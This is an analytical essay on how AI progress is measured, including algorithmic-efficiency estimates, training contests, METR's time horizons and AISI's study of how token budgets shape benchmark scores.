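Methods and compute changed together historically, but an experimenter can vary them independently. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and replaced one modern component at a time with its older version, such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters or the way the model represents word order. Individually, most of the modern components saved less than half of the compute. Combined with the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they gave a gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×. Multiplying the gains reported in separate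 papers would therefore exaggerate the total.

When both designs were trained at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening.

Suppose that a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by an amount proportional to C^(−u) with the old method and C^(−v) with the new one, where C is training compute and v is larger than u. To match a new-method model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(v/u). The gain is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's, so it grows as C^(v/u − 1). If v/u were 1.25, raising compute 10,000-fold would make the gain ten times larger. SLALOM's iterative solver likewise helped more on larger problems.

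Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, and estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a gain of 352×. They attribute a further 3.7× to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for enlarging the model and its training data in equal proportion. The previous rule made models too large for their data, which mattered little until budgets grew. Everything else gave 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. That falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and better data and innovations they did not test could account for the difference.

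On this account, much of the measured progress did not require continued invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which the field adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual method would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

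The choice of reference model makes an equally large difference. A current type of transformer, which activates only part of its network for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. As compute budgets rise, its measured efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to the ordinary transformer stays constant.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution, at only 7.2×. In their equation, the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale. If its advantage actually grows with scale, the equation counts the rest of the gain as part of the yearly trend, because compute budgets rose each year.

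The 352× figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. It also depends on the slope measured for LSTMs, which few people have tried to tune at large scale and which might do better if well tuned. But the gap between the two architectures widened even within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and it's hard to see how one multiplier per year could describe that.

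### Why the estimates differ

Converted to yearly rates, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3× | Methods of 2012 and 2023 on tiny models |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | Networks as accurate as AlexNet |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing budgets | 2.1× | The same methods at the typical budget of each year |
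| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | Prediction of text |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Time horizon |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | Capability across benchmarks |
| Cheapest model at each benchmark level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | Any model that reaches the level |

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level. The top of that range is in the last row, which tracks how quickly models that use less compute catch up with a level that a model using more has already reached. In that row, 16× is the median over benchmark levels, and 60× is a weighted average of the same data, which a few extreme levels pull upward. Small models often learn from the output of larger ones (distillation), and their compute totals leave out what was spent on the larger model. This kind of figure is needed to estimate how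 soon a capability can be copied with little compute, but it is much less useful for estimating how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed budget.

Better data is harder to classify. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether models needed less text because the text was better or because the methods made better use of it. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a new dataset's creators claimed a tenfold saving in compute, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Data probably matters more for benchmarks than for predicting ordinary text, because developers can pay experts to write examples of the same kinds of problems a benchmark contains. This may partly explain why estimates based on benchmarks are higher.

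OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a small public project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with $73 of training, about 600 times less. Byrnes tried to break down this well-documented saving, and suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better data. Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models and chose these guesses to reach the right total, but they show how little of a 600-fold saving may come from better learning methods alone.

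Byrnes also warns about counting the same gain twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. That is a 1.5× gain in one sense, but a compute estimate that assumed 60% use of the new chips already includes it. Measuring compute by the number of operations actually carried out avoids the problem.

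### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Most of these calculations rely on outside estimates of training compute, because the leading developers usually keep the true figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

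backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the initial one. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to have used more. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs anywhere have probably passed 10²⁶ operations.

If outsiders have overestimated Claude's compute, they have also underestimated how much its methods contribute. In C = k·log F + b, where F is compute and b is the contribution of methods, a fivefold overestimate of F lowers the estimate of b by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, which is most of a year's progress. A constant error lowers the estimate equally in every year, so the estimated rate of progress changes only if the error has grown over time.

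The disclosure alone isn't enough to calculate a rate, which would require the actual compute of models from at least two years. It gives only an upper limit for most of one year's models. Still, it comes from someone who can see the figures, and it conflicts with some research done without access to them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, and credits methods shared across the industry with a factor of only 7.5.

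Both could be partly right. The same paper finds that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for a given capability, so private methods may matter far more than shared ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but that it has no access to their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

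### Contests on a fixed machine

Having everyone train on the same machine removes this guesswork. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, competitors try to train a small language model to a target loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The data are fixed, and the model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token. Every record comes with its code and training curve, so one can also estimate how many operations the run used.

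Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Software that ran the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1×, probably because the starting program was already well optimised. (Small changes can still count for something. Byrnes notes that one update to a standard programming library cut the record time by about 9%.)

At fixed data and model size, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of roughly 30. That is about 1.6× a year over the seven years since GPT-2, which the starting program imitated, or more than 5× a year over the two years of the contest. The longer period is fairer because competitors could use everything that researchers had published since 2019. Adding an estimate for better data raises the seven-year rate to about 2.2× a year.

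The retraining experiments imply a rate of 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023 for models that take about 10¹⁸ operations to train, almost the same as the contest's rate. The agreement is partly luck, because in the years that both cover, 2019 to 2023, the contest's rate implies a gain of 6.8× and the experiments imply only 2.9×. Some of the contest's gains may come from tuning to its target, and its founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. So far, though, the gains in a parallel contest for models of about 350 million parameters look similar.

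To measure better methods, a contest has to run every entry on the same machine. DAWNBench, an earlier contest, ranked entries by what they spent to reach a set accuracy on ImageNet. Within a year the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the operations needed for the same accuracy. The periods differ, but cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips evidently explain much of the drop in cost.

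The speedrun fixes the target and measures the time taken to reach it, so it is likely to run into the same problem as LINPACK. As runs get shorter, starting the software and loading the data take up a larger share of the measured time. A true fixed-time contest would give every competitor the same machine for, say, ten minutes and rank the models by loss. Loss has no natural unit of difficulty, since each further reduction tends to take more compute than the one before. But the organisers could run last year's winning program until it matched this year's winning loss. If that took 25 minutes instead of ten, the equivalent speedup would be 2.5.

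A ten-minute contest would miss any method that helps only with large compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Running the old and new programs on the same machine for ten minutes, two hours and a day would give an equivalent speedup for each duration. If the speedup rose with the time allowed, the new method would probably help a large developer more than the ten-minute result would indicate.

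## Choosing a task scale and a budget for language models

The organisers of a training contest can give every competitor the same machine for ten minutes, but anyone testing a finished language model must first decide what makes one task larger than another and what budget the model gets for each task. SLALOM measured task size in patches and the budget in seconds, but exam questions and software projects have no common unit of size, and a second of a model's work may occupy one chip or a thousand.

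### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a new model can solve geometry problems, the old one can't, and they are otherwise the same. The new model scores 5 points higher on a test where 5 of the 100 problems are geometry, and 40 points higher on a test where 40 are.

According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, such a score usually shows which of two models is better, but not by how much. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four. The practical value of a point also varies. In Grace's example of machine translation, the later points matter most, but a program that made a scientific breakthrough in one attempt in a hundred would already be extremely valuable.

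*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks so that models tested on different ones can be compared, but this doesn't supply the missing unit. Steps on the combined scale are equal only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and *General capability* gives good reasons to doubt that. So percentages are fairly safe for ranking models but much less safe for judging whether progress has sped up.

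### Disks in a tower

A puzzle that comes in every size has a natural unit. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of n disks therefore means moving the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

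Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models for the full list of moves in this puzzle and three others. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy collapsed as the tower grew, reaching zero by about ten disks. Near the collapse they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well short of their 64,000-token limit. Putting the solving procedure in the prompt made little difference.

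Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that the test did not distinguish being unable to solve the puzzle from being unable to write out such a long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models supplied one in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection explains only some of the failures. At about ten tokens a move, the list of moves for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and the list for 13 takes 82,000, so no model could have passed at 13 disks or more, whatever it knew. But the list for ten disks takes only about 10,000. The short program isn't strong evidence of reasoning, since textbooks have printed it for decades.

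A small, steady error rate could also produce something that looks like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That gives 77% at eight disks, 36% at ten and 2% at twelve. The model is equally good at every move, but each extra disk doubles the number of chances to go wrong. (This doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning.)

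By the same arithmetic, an even chance of solving 20 disks requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. They called the model separately for each move, giving it the solving procedure, the current position and the previous move. They repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

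Solving the twenty-disk puzzle with three votes for each of its 1,048,575 moves takes at least 3.1 million calls, at a projected cost of a few thousand dollars. The models Apple tested had one answer of at most 64,000 tokens. The two results therefore don't conflict. Most of the difference between ten disks and twenty came from a better surrounding program and a far larger budget, so it is poor evidence that models improved.

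Even when a task has a natural unit of size, such as disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the largest size solved depends on what counts as an answer. A list of moves tests whether a model can carry out a simple rule without mistakes, while a program tests whether it knows the rule, and the same program works for any number of disks. Most useful tasks also can't be made larger one unit at a time.

### Human time as the size of a task

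METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's size by how long it takes a skilled person. This measure is the basis of the time horizon, and it puts very different tasks on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest takes a person about three seconds and involves picking out the shell script from four file names. Another takes about eight hours and involves speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

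They then timed people on the tasks. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or the researchers' estimate where there were none.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure, with a pass mark based on human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. With natural logarithms, their equation is equivalent to

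p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%) and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). If h is 100 minutes and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 20-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 21% of eight-hour tasks. The real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, close to the factor of five in this example.

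The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240).

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the earlier rate.

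### How far to trust the horizon

Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. Measuring more is expensive, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A single attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000.

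Horizon estimates become imprecise when a model reaches the end of the task scale, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's first estimate had been about 14.5 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed that figure to eight or twenty. METR (2026) also corrected a fitting error that had inflated recent horizons by more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by as much as 20%.

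The logistic fit can also wrongly lower a model's score for doing better on short tasks. According to *General capability*, if one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. The curve has only one slope for all lengths, and perfect results on short tasks make it steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help at the long end of the scale. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates, so the new figures probably have some of the same uncertainty.

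The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons, because an error in the human times tends to shift every model's horizon in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger participants, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

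The measured length of a task also depends heavily on who is timed. On a set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times better. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds roughly to work that a capable newcomer could do in eight hours and an experienced employee might do in one.

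The time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks that are easy for people, such as simple spatial puzzles, are hard for models, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that human time can't account for all improvements in AI.

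Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the 2-to-30-minute range, a small improvement in a model can make its time horizon appear to increase sharply.

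Minutes are a natural unit for the horizon if the aim is to measure human work, since they are a real quantity with a true zero. But they lead to odd conclusions as a measure of ability. According to *General capability*, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

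A logarithmic scale removes the oddity, but then the horizon looks much like the percentage score it was supposed to replace. On METR's tasks, each gain of six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The same essay suggests that the trend may be exponential partly because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the curve alone doesn't show ability growing exponentially. It would still be useful to know that models can take over jobs twice as long as before.

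Those jobs also have to resemble METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. In the November update, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work, and found the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from benchmark scores instead of using METR's measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap that large is hard to explain by extrapolation alone.

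### Why the horizon is not a fixed-time measure

The hours in a time horizon measure the size of a task by how long it takes a person. They correspond to the patches in SLALOM, and METR deliberately varies them from about a second to many hours. The model doesn't have to finish within the human time, or use all of it. METR says models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

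METR limits the tokens and time a model can use in each run. It also checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, so the limit mainly stops runaway attempts and doesn't ensure that old and new models use the same amount. METR also chooses the surrounding software to suit the model. These choices make sense for measuring the best each model can do. But a newer model may have a longer horizon partly because it uses more tokens on each task, since horizons change with the token budget.

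A model's fixed-budget horizon, h(B), is the length of task, measured by the time a human needs, on which the model succeeds half the time when it can use at most B on each attempt. Comparing two models' h(B) at the same B is like comparing the sizes of the SLALOM problems that two computers solve in one minute. METR publishes one horizon per model and doesn't hold B constant between models. To calculate h(B), an experimenter would have to choose a unit for B.

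### Seconds, tokens, operations and dollars

The unit used for the budget can change which model appears more efficient. Suppose model A uses 20 billion parameters to produce each token and model B uses 200 billion, and A solves a certain task with 60,000 tokens and B with 15,000. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so B uses a quarter as many tokens as A but about 2.5 times as many operations.

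| Budget unit | Model A | Model B | Needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60,000 | 15,000 | B |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | A |
| Seconds, at 300 and 100 tokens a second | 200 | 150 | B |
| Dollars, at $1 and $6 per million tokens | $0.06 | $0.09 | A |

Only B solves the task within 20,000 tokens, and only A solves it within 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. On a benchmark of many such tasks, the two limits would rank the models in opposite orders.

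Seconds matter most to someone waiting for an answer, and they fit the original idea of a fixed-time measure. But measuring in seconds also credits a model for running on faster chips or more of them. METR doesn't report how long models take because the time varies so much with the setup and the company running the model. Parallel runs make the time vary even more. If A's 60,000 tokens are four separate attempts of 15,000, the attempts can run side by side and finish in 50 seconds, which puts A ahead of B.

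Parallel runs can't shorten every task. In the solution for 20 disks, the votes on a move could run at the same time, but each move had to wait for the one before. At one second per move, the puzzle would take 12 days however many machines were available.

Token counts don't depend on the speed or price of chips, and most providers report them. But a token budget favours large models such as B, and model families divide text into tokens differently. The experimenter has to count the tokens from every parallel attempt, including discarded ones, or a system that makes a hundred attempts and submits the best will seem to use as few tokens as one that makes a single attempt. Tokens that the model reads can matter too, because a model working through a long task keeps rereading a growing record of its work.

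Operations are the best unit for isolating better methods, because the count doesn't change when chips get faster, prices fall, or the same work is spread over more machines. The main obstacle is that leading developers usually don't publish how many parameters their models use, so outsiders have to guess. The rule of two operations per parameter for each token also leaves out the work of relating that token to the earlier text, which can be considerable in long tasks.

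A limit on inference operations still leaves out training compute. If a developer uses more compute to train a small model, the model's horizon at a fixed B may rise, but the developer has partly shifted compute from inference to training.

A budget in dollars can cover almost anything, including the tools a model uses and the people who check its work. It also allows a comparison with human labour, for instance by limiting the model to a fraction of what a person would charge. But a price includes the cost of chips, the provider's profit and any discount. If B's provider halves its price, B's cost in the example falls from $0.09 to $0.045 and B moves ahead of A, although neither model has changed. Using prices from a single date for all tests of the same models prevents such changes in ranking, but each provider's profit margin still affects the ranking.

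Dollars or seconds are usually the right unit for a buyer's budget. Someone who wants to know whether methods have improved should use operations if the developer discloses enough to count them. Otherwise, comparing token use between models of similar size is a reasonable substitute. If an experimenter records the tokens read and written in every attempt, the elapsed time, the model version and the prices on that date, others can apply a different limit later. Converting the results to operations would also require the number of parameters used per token, which perhaps only the developer knows.

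## Measuring performance across a range of budgets

If experimenters record how many tokens a model has used when it first solves each task, they can use one long run to work out its score under any smaller budget and plot a curve of score against budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, plotted such curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

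### The design of the study

The main experiment tests every combination of six models, five benchmarks and two kinds of feedback. The models are three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all of which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. McFadyen and colleagues also included AISI's existing data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which added the other six models.

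| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software so that it passes tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Answer medical queries, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
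| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer specialist questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Break into a test system and find a hidden string | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

Each model made five runs at every task with feedback and five without. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it received a grade of right or wrong (or, on HealthBench, the number of points earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cyber data include only runs with feedback.

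A large cap doesn't help if the model stops early or runs out of room to read its earlier work. So after each answer, the program prompted the model to improve it or try another approach, up to 999 times. When the record of the work passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. A separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple, so a more elaborate setup might get better results from the same models.

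### From runs to a curve

For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any answer is right and 0 if none is, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used by the time of the first right answer. With N runs, the curve is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · [κᵢ ≤ t]

where the bracket is 1 if the run had its right answer within t tokens, and 0 otherwise. S(t) is therefore the share of runs that had succeeded by t tokens. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, sᵢ is the run's best score and κᵢ is the point at which the model first reached it.

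To test for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and convert the gain to a rate per tenfold rise:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The divisor is about 0.301. If g is below 1 percentage point, they count the curve as having levelled off.

Suppose that 100 runs have a cap of 10 million tokens, and that 30 have succeeded by 0.5 million, 40 by 1 million, 60 by 5 million and 62 by 10 million. Then g is 2/0.301, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the curve is still rising and 62% is a lower bound. An experimenter with a cap of 1 million would have reported 40%, but could have seen that the curve was still rising steeply, because g at that cap is 10/0.301, or 33 points.

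The threshold is strict for samples of this size. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget gives g = 0.7, and two give 1.3. On FrontierMath, with only 60 runs for each combination of model and feedback type, a single late success gives 5.5. One or two lucky runs can therefore produce a verdict of "still rising". *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the earlier study behind the data on The Last Ones, reported no plateau, whereas McFadyen and colleagues find a plateau for two of five models with their test.

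The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in score at the same budget. The horizontal gap is the ratio of the budgets that reach the same score, which is an equivalent speedup counted in tokens. If the old model's curve levels off below the new model's score, no such ratio exists, because the old model would not reach that score at any budget.

A curve read off long runs may also differ from one built from separate tests at each budget. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, points out that a model may work differently if it knows its budget, as a person would plan differently for a day than for a week. The two methods agree only if the early part of a run doesn't depend on how much budget remains. METR does not know how large the effect is in practice.

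### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each cap with the score at the budget that published tests typically allow. Many published tests limit turns or hours instead of tokens, so the researchers estimated how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached those limits. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they started from the highest published limit.

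| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the logarithm of the rise in budget. This adjustment matters for TerminalBench, where the gain is small because the budget rose by only a third. All six models were still improving at the cap, as were all ten on the Cyber CTFs. On HealthBench, performance barely improved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold, and every model had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

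The measured gain depends as much on the starting budget as on the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 article based partly on the same study, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that gain comes at budgets below the table's starting points of 7.3 and 16 million tokens.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models, with a spread nearly as large as the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably somewhat too high because McFadyen and colleagues set the starting budget too low. They applied the usual limit of 64,000 tokens to tokens read and written together, but that limit normally covers only the tokens a model writes.

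A curve can flatten for reasons other than a lack of ability. Without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended 92% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all of those on HealthBench. Only the remaining 8% on SWE-Bench Pro used up their tokens, so few runs were left to raise the curve near the cap. The models may have run out of ideas, but a different setup might have given them new ones. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably levelled off because it got stuck early in the attack, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, because it had already completed most of the steps.

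### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that the older one never solved, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach. *Efficiency* is how few tokens the model writes before it solves one of those tasks.

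They then fitted a trend to each quantity by release date, allowing for the difficulty of the tasks. The fitted changes from the oldest to the newest model, at average difficulty, are:

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
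| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, by very different amounts.

The way tasks enter the comparison might explain some of this unevenness. A model's efficiency counts only the tasks it can solve, and newer models solve harder ones, which tend to take more tokens. A new model could thus use fewer tokens on every old task and still have a higher average. To check, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The saving on the Cyber CTFs shrank from 75% to 60%, the saving on TerminalBench grew from 33% to 39%, and Humanity's Last Exam still showed no clear change. So the selection of tasks has some effect, but it doesn't account for the pattern. (On FrontierMath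 only four tasks were left, too few to analyse.)

A more likely reason is that models can't skip much of the work. A model that has to search a network or run a test suite must still take those steps, however good it is. This fits AISI's finding, described below, that even the successful run with the fewest tokens uses more of them on tasks that take people longer. This reason doesn't explain why the largest saving came on the Cyber CTFs, where a clever model may sometimes find a shortcut.

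Averages over tasks also hide some declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Why a low cap cuts off the longest tasks

AISI compared the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The relation is a power law,

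tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵃ

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a good deal.

The exponent may be somewhat too low. Only solved tasks have a lowest token count, so the fit omits tasks that needed more tokens than the cap, and these are likely to be the long ones. AISI's own illustration is much steeper than the fitted relation. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and a week's work at billions, roughly a millionfold increase. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by only 2,400.

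Models reach a fixed token cap first on long tasks. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a lower cap, every model would have failed, and the test could not have shown which of them had the necessary skills.

A capped budget can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose an old model can manage tasks of up to one hour however many tokens it gets, and a model released a year later can manage tasks of up to eight hours given enough tokens. If the cap allows only two hours' worth of work, the measured limit rises from one hour to two, which is one doubling in a year instead of the actual three.

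AISI's cyber results show the same effect. For one recent model, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The frontier time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower cap, over a somewhat longer period. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months.

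If the token cap had been the only obstacle, then by the power law, 20 times as many tokens would have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, so many of the longer tasks must have failed for other reasons.

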